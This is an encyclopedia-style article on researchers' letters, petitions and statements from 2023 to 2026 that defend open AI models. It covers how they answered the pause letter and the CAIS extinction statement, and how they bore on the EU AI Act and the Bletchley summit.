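# Researchers' public statements defending open AI development against letters on AI risk

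## The risk letters of 2023 and the meaning of "open" AI

Since 2023, groups of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have published letters, petitions and statements defending open AI development, which means releasing models, code and research so that others can use and examine them. Most of these were replies to public letters in which other researchers and technology executives had asked companies and governments to slow or control the most capable AI systems because of severe risks, including human extinction.

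The dispute divided the founders of modern AI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep neural networks, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). These networks, which underlie today's chatbots, learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. By the end of 2023, Hinton and Bengio had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*.

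### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and usually called the pause letter, was the first of the risk letters to reach a wide public. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of the text only when the institute asked them to sign.

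Their central demand was that all AI laboratories stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer; if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. In the meantime laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted measures that would outlast the pause:

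- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to identify synthetic content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

They added that they did not want to halt AI development in general.

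Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Elon Musk's, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced Bengio's signature the same day. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication. Unverified names may explain part of the gap, since the institute acknowledged that people had maliciously added some names before the official release.

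The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released its own statement on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* counted more than 300 signatories at release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Existential risk* pointed out that LeCun and the whole of Meta were missing, and noted in the same passage that Meta had an open-source policy.

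The CAIS statement proposes no specific policy, so a signatory could favour licences, a treaty or more research. This made the statement easy to sign, but opponents had to guess which measures would follow.

### Why the Bletchley summit drew letters

The next occasion for letters was the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK government convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Earlier letters had addressed laboratories, governments in general and the public, but the letter-writers could now address ministers who would be meeting on a set date.

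The subject officials chose for the summit also bore directly on openness. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, limited the scope mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It singled out two dangers, misuse (for instance in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over the systems. It warned that much more powerful models might soon appear and could by default reach "a wide range of actors, including those who might wish us harm". This warning described as a hazard what people who publish models for download ordinarily do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day's roundtables, lists licensing and open-source models together on the agenda of the session on national policy.

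The summit had around 100 participants, and many of those not invited wrote letters instead. More than 100 civil society organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October that the summit was a "closed door event" dominated by large technology firms, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). TechInformed's *Tech leaders challenge UK PM Rishi Sunak ahead of AI summit* described several such letters that week, and smaller AI firms were among the groups asking to be heard. President Joe Biden also issued an executive order on AI that week, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), so a public statement might be read in Washington as well as London. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hosted the Joint Statement, which appeared on the eve of the summit.

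### Open weights, open source and open science

The signatories of these texts used "open" to mean at least three different things. The differences start from the parts of a trained model, which are a file of numbers (the parameters, or "weights", that training produces) and some code to run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, refuse them or switch the service off.

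Signatories of a July 2026 company letter, which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprinted, described open-weight models as ones "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is the standard example. A user who has the weights needs no permission from the developer and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples so that it behaves differently. The user may not learn how the developer made the model, because, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* explains, developers typically publish the weights without necessarily releasing the training data or source code.

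Open-source AI is a stricter category. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. Weights alone do not fully secure the freedoms to study and modify, because understanding or rebuilding a model requires knowing what went into it. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, lists further requirements under version 1.0 of the definition: the source code for training, the source code that produced the dataset, a complete list of the data, and the dataset itself "when allowed". OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, qualifies as open-source AI, but Llama does not.

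The dispute over the definition is about the words "when allowed." Under this wording, a model can qualify as open source even if its developer cannot lawfully publish the training data, such as medical records, so an outsider may have an "open-source" model and still be unable to reproduce it.

Open science is an older practice than open source or open weights. Researchers publish their methods, data and results so that others can check them and build on them. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is an example among language models. The group trained models of several sizes on public data and released copies saved at many stages, so that other researchers could study how abilities develop during training. Pythia is also on the OSPO Alliance's list of open-source AI and has open weights, so a single project can be open in all three senses.

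But each can also occur without the others. Llama has open weights but does not qualify as open source. A laboratory can practice open science by publishing a full account of an experiment while keeping the resulting model private. James Landay wrote in Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren’t enough* that open weights address the question "Can I run this?", while open source addresses whether one can trust the model, improve it and build on it. In his view, almost every laboratory, American or Chinese, was still addressing only the first question.

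The distinction matters because the strongest objections to openness concern weights, while much of its good reputation comes from open science and open-source software. A malicious user needs only the weights to run a model or strip out its safeguards; a training log or a list of data adds little. The Joint Statement asked for investment in "a spectrum of approaches — from open source to open science" and acknowledged that its signatories differed on how developers should release models. A reader can accept its case for shared research and still reject the release of a particular model's weights.

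### How rules for developers reach open models

Neither the pause letter nor the CAIS statement mentions open release. The pause would not have affected any open model then available, and the Future of Life Institute described its target as "a very small pool of actors". The conflict with open release arises later, when legislators turn a general demand for control into rules. These rules usually place duties on the developer, many of which assume that the developer still controls the model.

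Licensing is the clearest case. A company would need a permit to build or deploy a model above a certain level of capability, and the permit would require it to screen users, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can do all of this, but a developer that has published the weights cannot, because the copies are on other people's machines. According to the record of the Bletchley roundtables, it is "impossible to withdraw" an open model with dangerous capabilities after release. Supporters of open weights, including the companies behind the letter of July 2026, concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). A licence that requires developers to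 be able to withdraw a model therefore bans open release at that level of capability, even if nobody who drafted it was thinking about open models.

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers. The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model will be, so a pause could apply to all runs above a set amount. This is practical because an authority can estimate the computation before the model exists. It also ties the rule to whoever carried out the original run. Fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of that computation, so a person who removes the safeguards from a large open model would normally stay far below the threshold. The regulator must then either exempt the altered version or hold the original developer responsible for it.

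The second choice is a form of liability for downstream use. The pause letter's signatories asked for liability without specifying who should bear it. If the law makes developers pay for harm their users cause, a company with a closed model can limit its exposure by refusing customers and fixing faults. A developer of open weights does not know who its users are and cannot stop them. A university group or small company facing liability with no clear limit would be prudent not to publish.

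Mozilla soon applied this reasoning to a California bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024 as a safety measure for frontier models, and Mozilla (2024) asked the governor to consider "the serious harms that this bill may do to the open-source ecosystem".

People who want controls on AI need not be hostile to openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay of August 2026, reports that a few AI safety organisations have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, and that they present this effect as "collateral damage". The essayist belongs to the same circle but admits to an incomplete view of it, so the remark is only informed testimony. Some of the pause letter's demands, such as public funding for safety research and audits before release, suit open and closed models equally well.

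### How a letter can claim scientific authority

The signatories on each side wanted officials to take their position as the considered view of people who understand AI. They were seeking scientific authority, which people have when the public or officials accept them as speaking for what is known in a scientific field. Scientists ordinarily earn it through peer review, in which other specialists examine a study's methods and evidence before publication, and through independent groups repeating their results. An open letter goes through neither process. It reports no experiment, and most of the signatories do not help write it.

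A signed letter can still claim authority because officials often have nothing better to go on. A minister cannot judge whether some future model might escape human control, and tests on existing models do not settle the matter. The beliefs of informed people are then a reasonable substitute for proof, and a signature puts a belief on public record under the name of someone with a reputation to lose. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set out to supply such evidence. The preamble to its statement describes the aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners, writers of standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists. The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists and government experts agreed rules there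 for research on recombinant DNA, after scientists had halted their own experiments.

People who sign a letter may nevertheless believe only part of it. Struckman and Kupiec, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They signed to draw the attention of developers, regulators and the public to the speed of development. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The study shows that some eminent signatories rejected claims in the letter, but it cannot show how common such reservations were, because it is a course paper without peer review and its sample is small and self-selected.

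CAIS avoided most of that problem by asking people to agree to a single sentence, but that sentence gave lawmakers almost no guidance on what to do. The Joint Statement is longer and contains more claims, so the same caution applies to its 1,821 signatures. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both statements.

### Main texts, March 2023 to October 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute issues the pause letter.
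- 30 May 2023: CAIS releases its statement on extinction risk.
- July 2023: Meta (2023) publishes a statement of support for its open release of Llama 2, with names from business, government and universities.
- 25 October 2023: the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice call for US policies on AI in a letter entitled "AI Licensing for a Better Future".
- 30 October 2023: civil society organisations write to Rishi Sunak about the Bletchley summit.
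- 31 October 2023: the Joint Statement appears.
- 25 March 2024: Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urge the US government to be cautious about regulating the publication of open models.
- August 2024: Mozilla, EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face publish comments on SB 1047.
- 22 September 2025: the date the Future of Life Institute gives for its Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit AI of that kind until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has 134,015 signatures.
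- November 2025: 44 companies and other organisations ask European lawmakers to put openness at the core of digital policy, as MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025) reports.
- 24 March 2026: the Future of Life Institute publishes the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- 22 July 2026: more than 200 start-ups write to the US government against a ban on foreign open-weight models.
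- 24 July 2026: technology companies publish "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Xinhua counted 32 signatories that day; Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

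## The first replies: researchers' petitions and letters from March to September 2023

The pause letter was in the news on 29 March 2023, and the first replies came the same day. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who runs the start-up Landing AI, wrote on Twitter that a six-month moratorium was "a terrible idea", Fortune reported. He added that only governments could enforce it, and that they would set a terrible precedent by pausing technologies they did not understand. The German non-profit LAION also opened a petition that day for a different policy.

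Researchers who disagree with a risk letter have reason to reply, because officials may take their silence for agreement. Ng was open about this motive in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a public letter written that April. He complained that "AI doomsayers" had done a much better job than optimists of framing the story of AI, and he called on colleagues to answer them. But a reply that only rejects a pause gives officials no policy to adopt, so most of the critics also proposed an alternative.

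### LAION's petition for a public supercomputer

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, began in the summer of 2021. It is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset of links to images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. The petition has four named authors: Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher; Huu Nguyen, a former lawyer who runs an AI company; Robert Kaczmarczyk, LAION's medical lead; and Jenia Jitsev, a researcher at the Jülich supercomputing centre.

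*Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), a petition on openPetition, calls on the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to establish a publicly funded supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised processors used to train large models. Machine-learning and supercomputing specialists would run the centre, elected institutions would oversee it, and its models would be open source. The petition compares the centre to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly.

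They argued that universities, government agencies and whole countries were coming to rely on a few companies that disclosed little about their models. Outside researchers could send requests to GPT-4 but could not see its training data, so they could not establish what it had learned. They also argued that academics and enthusiasts would find and address risks faster with open models of GPT-4's size, and that a pause would slow this work, because secretive companies or states would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems.

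That last step assumes that some developers would keep working during a pause. The pause letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included every key developer, and LAION gave no reason why this was impossible. The version of its petition on openPetition calls a slowdown "misguided", while the version on LAION's own website, *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), is milder and calls it "understandable but untenable".

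The authors took some dangers seriously. They wanted the centre to include safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biological research, where experts would handle high-risk work and design countermeasures. The results would be public. They did not say whether the centre would withhold a model that its laboratories judged too dangerous to release, the case that matters most to people worried about open weights.

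LAION's founders explained the size of the machine to a German technology news site a few weeks later. GPT-4's training took several weeks on about 25,000 processors, according to estimates Hahn cites in *Top researchers on the AI Act*. The processors must be in one place because they constantly exchange results during training. Training across five sites with 5,000 processors each would take at least ten times as long. Schuhmann put the cost of a 25,000-processor machine at around 2 billion euros. At the same price per processor, the petition's 100,000 would cost about 8 billion euros.

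Signatures came quickly at first and then slowed. The Decoder counted more than 2,000 early on, against a target of 10,000, but the total was only 3,627 when the collection closed on 28 June 2023. openPetition lists the petition as "failed" and notes that the organiser did not submit it, but the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection ended. Neither entry indicates that any of the five addressees replied.

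Some critics in openPetition's comment section thought that faster progress would itself be catastrophic, and others accused LAION of building its datasets from artists' copyrighted work. A comment signed "Thomas Dietterich, Oregon, USA", the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher, supported a public computing facility but complained that the petition oversold large language models, which it called too untruthful for most applications. Analytics India Magazine's *‘Pause of Giant AI Experiments’ is A Misguided Approach* cited Stable Diffusion, whose developer did not permit sexual images. Once the model was public, other developers found ways to produce them.

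Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European group that campaigns for digital public goods, saw the petition more favourably. In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), he valued it for giving governments a role beyond regulating commercial AI, that of building a public alternative. The idea came up again in July 2024, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed pooling European AI resources as CERN does for physics, according to the think tank CFG, whose account does not credit LAION.

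### LeCun and Ng against the pause

On 7 April 2023 Yann LeCun joined Ng for a live online conversation, which Ng's teaching company, DeepLearning.AI, advertised as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). VentureBeat reported that it drew thousands of viewers.

LeCun's main argument was that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but that there was no point in regulating research, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He said that a call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". This distinction does not apply well to the pause letter, because its signatories wanted to halt the successors of GPT-4, and LeCun himself described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development.

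Ng argued that the letter's premises about harm were unrealistic and that a pause would delay useful applications. He also thought it would achieve little, since six months is short compared with the decades he expected human-level AI to take. Someone who expects it much sooner could accept his logic and still reject that conclusion. Ng preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. The pause letter's signatories had already asked for audits and publicly funded safety research, so the two sides disagreed less about remedies than the event's title suggests.

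Openness was a side issue in the conversation. LeCun called himself a strong proponent of open research and regretted that OpenAI had become secretive, but only in answer to a question about Yoshua Bengio. When a viewer asked whether a few companies might come to own the most advanced models, LeCun was not worried and Ng was only slightly worried, because both saw a competitive market. LAION had treated the same prospect as the main reason to act.

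One of Ng's arguments works against open weights. He rejected the Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Asilomar conference because, he said, nobody can call back an escaped pathogen, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. Such an order could withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4, but not a model whose weights are public.

### The British Computer Society's letter

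The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the UK's professional body for computing. In its first reply, a paper by its fellows, BCS argued that a pause would not work in practice and would delay research on climate change and disease. Much like LAION, it also thought a pause would give an advantage to "bad actors".

BCS then invited signatures for an open letter on 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement, and published it on 18 July, according to Fortune (2023). More than 1,370 people had signed by then, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The letter is three sentences long and begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The other two sentences concern Britain's chance to lead in professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct and "fully resourced regulation".

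This claim is the most direct contradiction of the CAIS statement among the early replies, and the letter offers no argument for it. It is also unclear how many signatories meant to make it. BCS's sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, stated that people who added their names agreed the UK could help lead on international standards, in a sentence that did not mention existential risk. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* quoted one signatory, the founder of a security start-up, who found the threat "too far-fetched", and another, Hema Purohit of BCS, who gave the need for rules on testing and governance as a reason for signing.

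The letter is a borderline case here because it does not defend openness. Its signatories answered the risk letters and also thought a pause was the wrong remedy, but they argued that safety depends on the competence of the people who build AI. Rashik Parmar, the society's chief executive, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. A strict version of that rule would exclude much of the open-source community, whose contributors are often unpaid volunteers without formal qualifications.

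### LAION's April letter on the EU's AI Act

By the spring of 2023, open developers faced a more immediate threat from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. The European Parliament was still settling its position on the Act. In Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso wrote that Parliament was expected to exempt most open-source components, but not foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. LAION and similar groups wanted to build such models.

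LAION wrote to the Parliament on 28 April, according to its announcement, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). Hahn reported that about nine members received the letter. The letter's supporters included the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of leading AI researchers; the German AI Association, with more than 400 member companies; and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a widely used type of neural network.

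In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, the case for open-source AI has four parts:

- Safety: researchers and authorities can audit a model, identify its risks and prepare countermeasures when the data, code and weights are available.
- Competition: small and medium-sized firms can build on open models and need not rely on a handful of large suppliers.
- Security: hospitals, agencies or companies can adapt a model on their own machines without sending private data to another firm.
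- Sovereignty: without open models Europe would depend on foreign companies and might pass "a point-of-no-return", after which it could only consume technology that others controlled.

Only the first of these concerns the dangers described in the risk letters. The other three are reasons to want open models whether or not they are safe, and they suited a Parliament that was also worried about European industry.

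"We welcome the EU's commitment to AI regulation, and we champion AI oversight," the signatories wrote. They objected to duties that a developer could not meet once a model was public. People with "no formal relationship to the original developer" can inspect and modify an open model, and the signatories stressed that this was the purpose of releasing it. They argued that if the law treated every foundation model as high-risk, open research could become difficult or impossible and large suppliers of closed models would gain.

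They therefore asked for rules proportionate to actual risk and for exemptions, "where appropriate", from duties designed for closed models sold as a service. They also renewed the petition's request for public supercomputers, this time for Europe alone. The highest-risk systems, identified by "broad scientific consensus", could be tested there under strict security.

The letter's organisers saw a connection to the pause letter, although their text does not mention it. The signatories objected to the legal category of "general purpose AI" as vague and scientifically unsupported. Schuhmann told Hahn that the category came from Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and had addressed a parliamentary hearing on the Act in March 2022. Tegmark's slides from the hearing are public, but the claim that the drafters took the category from him comes from an opponent.

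Warso sympathised with the letter but disagreed on one important point. She argued that foundation models carry inherent risks that measures at the application level cannot fully address, so some safeguards have to apply during research and development. She thought the design of these safeguards should take account of what open projects already disclose.

### The July paper by six organisations

The rules for foundation models that Parliament adopted in June prompted a more technical reply. EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION, Creative Commons, Open Future and the code-sharing company GitHub published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* on 26 July 2023. According to Open Future's announcement (2023), they meant it for the autumn negotiations between Parliament and the EU's member governments. The central worry, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open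 source*, was that the Act might regulate open-source projects as though they were commercial products.

The six organisations went through Parliament's Article 28b, which listed the duties of foundation-model developers, and identified the ones that a volunteer project could not carry out:

- A quality management system presupposes a definite product and staff who know the law.
- Independent auditors cost money, although anyone can already examine an open model.
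- Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure the energy that a training run consumes. EleutherAI added that cloud providers treat some of this information as proprietary.
- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years, but an informal group may have nobody who can take on that duty. EleutherAI itself had no legal existence for almost three years.

They illustrated the value of openness with Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into glamorous portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B. Because that dataset was public and searchable, a journalist could find training images that encouraged this behaviour, which would have been impossible with a closed dataset. The example supports the claim that openness helps people diagnose such faults, but it does not show that openness prevents them, since Stable Diffusion was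 itself an open model.

The paper goes further than the other early replies in accepting duties for open developers. Its signatories wrote that openness and transparency are not "sufficient alone" and that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability. They proposed a lower tier of duties for all foundation models that developers put into service or on the market: transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply to commercial models and to those above a threshold that a new European AI Office would set and review.

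The six organisations weakened this concession by separately asking lawmakers to confirm that collaboratively developing open-source components and placing them in a public repository does not count as putting them into service or on the market. A group that uploaded a powerful model without selling it might then be exempt from all the duties, including those in the lower tier. The organisations took this approach from EU proposals on software, under which the manufacturer who builds a free component into a product is responsible for the result.

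### What changed in LAION's September letter

LAION wrote to the Parliament again on 21 September 2023. Its announcement, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), listed nine ELLIS board members by name, whereas the April letter had listed the network and only some of its members. LeCun was now a supporter too, and the German AI Association was no longer on the list.

In April LAION had written that open-source AI promotes safety through transparency. Its September letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, makes a stronger claim, that open models are "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts" because a larger community can find and repair their faults, as happens with the Linux operating system. The letter adds no evidence from AI models themselves. Hahn's editors had already answered the Linux analogy in the spring by citing Log4j, an open-source component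 in which a serious flaw had been found.

LAION's requests had also changed. The April signatories wanted law that open projects could comply with, while the September signatories wanted law that "distinctly favors" open models and regulates applications much more than the underlying models, an approach Warso had rejected in May. They suggested that companies release their base models and keep the rights to versions tuned for particular industries. The requests no longer included public supercomputers or the sentence welcoming regulation.

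The two new arguments were that other scientists can repeat experiments on an open model and check its developer's claims, and that sharing one model saves the energy several companies would spend training near-identical ones. Neither argument depends on a view about catastrophic risk. The older argument about European independence has lasted longest. In November 2025, companies and civil society groups made it the central argument of the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*.

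### Which texts answered a risk letter, and which a draft law

| Text | Date in 2023 | Prompt | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION petition | 29 March | Pause letter | Public supercomputer for open models |
| LeCun–Ng broadcast | 7 April | Pause letter | Regulate products, not research |
| LAION's April letter | 28 April | Draft AI Act; indirectly, the Future of Life Institute's influence on it | Proportionate rules, exemptions, public computing power |
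| BCS letter | 18 July | Pause letter and CAIS statement | Professional standards |
| Paper by six organisations | 26 July | Draft AI Act | Two tiers of duties |
| LAION's September letter | 21 September | Draft AI Act | Rules that favour open models |

Only LAION's April letter can be said to answer both, and only because of what Schuhmann told a journalist, since the letter itself names no risk letter. The distinction affects what a signature is evidence of. Anyone who signed the BCS letter was denying that AI threatens humanity's existence. The supporters of LAION's two letters to Parliament took no position on extinction, so a researcher could consistently have signed the CAIS statement in May and LAION's letter in September.

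## The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness: how it was made and what it says

The Joint Statement appeared on 31 October 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, forty days after LAION's second letter to the European Parliament. Unlike LAION's letter, which was about a particular bill, the Joint Statement has no addressee. Mozilla published it on its website with the signatures underneath.

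Mozilla did not name the drafters. The first two signatories are Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation. They were probably the organisers, since they explained and defended the statement together a week later, and Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) calls it "our letter".

### Between the executive order and the summit

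The Joint Statement came out the day after President Biden issued his executive order on AI and the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Some academics thought parts of the order favoured private companies over open-source developers. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the order "could have huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science. The Joint Statement does not mention the order. More than 70 people had signed the statement by 2 November, according to the newsletter Techpresso (2023). Collecting that many names usually takes some days, so the drafters had probably settled the text before they could read the order.

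The UK summit more likely prompted the statement. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had organised the pause letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that he said in September he was "pretty hopeful" that the UK process was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI development. People who had opposed the pause therefore had a reason to speak before the ministers met.

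Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Mozilla among the supporters of another protest that week, the civil society letter of 30 October, which complained that large technology firms dominated the summit. Eleven organisations that did attend then published their own letter, arguing that the summit neglected present harms such as discrimination and job losses. Those two letters were about who was heard and which harms were considered, whereas the Joint Statement was about open models.

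### How journalists described it

The signatories had named no opponent, and reporters gave different accounts of whom or what they were opposing. In *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Wodecki (2023) covered the statement under the heading "Open source AI crowd disagrees". He presented it as a reply to the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, a focus that LeCun and Ng considered misguided and likely to lead to over-regulation. Scientific American included it in a passage on regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, so its readers would have taken the signatories to be objecting to the influence of large companies.

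LeCun got most of the attention. Techpresso's headline was about "Meta's Chief AI and 70 others", although he is seventeenth on Mozilla's list. Techpresso also said the signing took place at the summit, but the statement came out before the summit began. On 29 October, in a post that Dazed reproduced, LeCun had accused Hinton and Bengio of helping people who wanted to ban open AI research, so the statement was easy to read as his side of that quarrel.

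Wodecki reported about 150 signatures on 2 November. Surman and François reported more than 1,500 other signatories on 7 November, and there are now 1,821 in total. By these figures, most people signed in the five days after the first press reports, and at most about 320 signed later. Many of those who signed after the first reports may have seen a journalist's account of the statement's purpose before reading the statement itself.

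### The argument, in order

The statement is about 360 words long. The signatories begin by writing that AI governance is at "a critical juncture" and that reducing "current and future harms" requires openness, transparency and broad access, which need to be "a global priority". The CAIS sentence, as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, also uses the phrase "global priority", and it ranks extinction with "other societal-scale risks". The Joint Statement's signatories use a similar phrase, "society-scale harm", in their next paragraph. The drafters may have borrowed both phrases deliberately to put openness where the earlier signatories had put extinction, but they never said so, and both phrases are common in policy writing.

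The signatories then concede that "openly available models come with risks and vulnerabilities," since malicious people can abuse them and "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them badly. Both dangers also exist with closed models. The signatories do not mention the danger specific to open weights, which is that nobody can withdraw them after release.

The Joint Statement responds to its own concession with two claims, one of which is that proprietary technologies have the same problems. This shows that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, but not whether open release adds to the danger. Settling that would require comparing what a malicious user can do with an open model to what the same person could already do without it. The organisers soon accepted this point. After a meeting at Columbia in February 2024, Mozilla described this comparison of marginal risk as "one promising approach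 to bringing rigor" to the debate.

The other claim is that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The signatories give no example, and they treat access and scrutiny as a single thing. A laboratory can let outside researchers examine a closed model under contract, which provides scrutiny without public access. A company can also publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, so that the public has access but can scrutinise only part of the work.

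"Safer" is also ambiguous, and the Joint Statement makes a single claim that covers two meanings of the word. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, an undated text with 30 names, separates them. The first meaning is that developers and users have what they need to make their products safe, and the economists think open-source AI generally helps with this. The second is that malicious people cannot misuse AI, and the economists acknowledge a "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks.

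In their harshest words, they then call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that "tight and proprietary control of foundational AI models" is the only path to protection from society-scale harm. The word "only" makes this claim easier to accept than its tone suggests. Someone who wants companies to lock up the weights of the most dangerous models could agree with it if they also want public audits and liability.

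The signatories do not explain why the idea would be dangerous, but the next paragraph suggests a reason. They warn that "quickly rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. They do not say what the wrong kind would be, so the warning is hard to disagree with. The harm they mention is economic. They return to safety two sentences later, when they call openness and transparency "essential ingredients" of safety, security and accountability. Something essential may not be sufficient, so this wording leaves room for rules, tests and even some limits on release.

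In a short paragraph, the signatories then acknowledge that people disagree about what "open" means in AI. They write that this debate "should not slow us down" and should instead encourage them to experiment "in a race to AI safety". "Slow us down" refers here to the debate over definitions, though a reader might take it as an answer to the pause letter, published seven months earlier.

They ask for investment in approaches ranging from open source to open science, for three purposes:

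- to understand AI's capabilities, risks and harms faster, through independent research and shared knowledge
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- to lower the barriers for new developers who focus on responsible AI

The joint statement and the pause letter both support monitoring, since the letter's signatories had also asked governments to track highly capable systems. The joint statement's call for lower barriers to entry is harder to reconcile with a pause. The Future of Life Institute thought a pause was feasible partly because few organisations could train the most advanced models. Each newcomer at that level would also have to be brought into an agreement.

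Near the end, the signatories admit to "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Mozilla later explained that some people in the field wanted staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and to wider groups later. Some cared more about openness in other components of AI systems, and some wanted every part to be as open as possible. Their motives also differed. Some valued openness for its own sake, while others saw it as a way to identify harms to civil rights, promote competition, or support consumers and workers who wanted a say in how AI is used in their communities.

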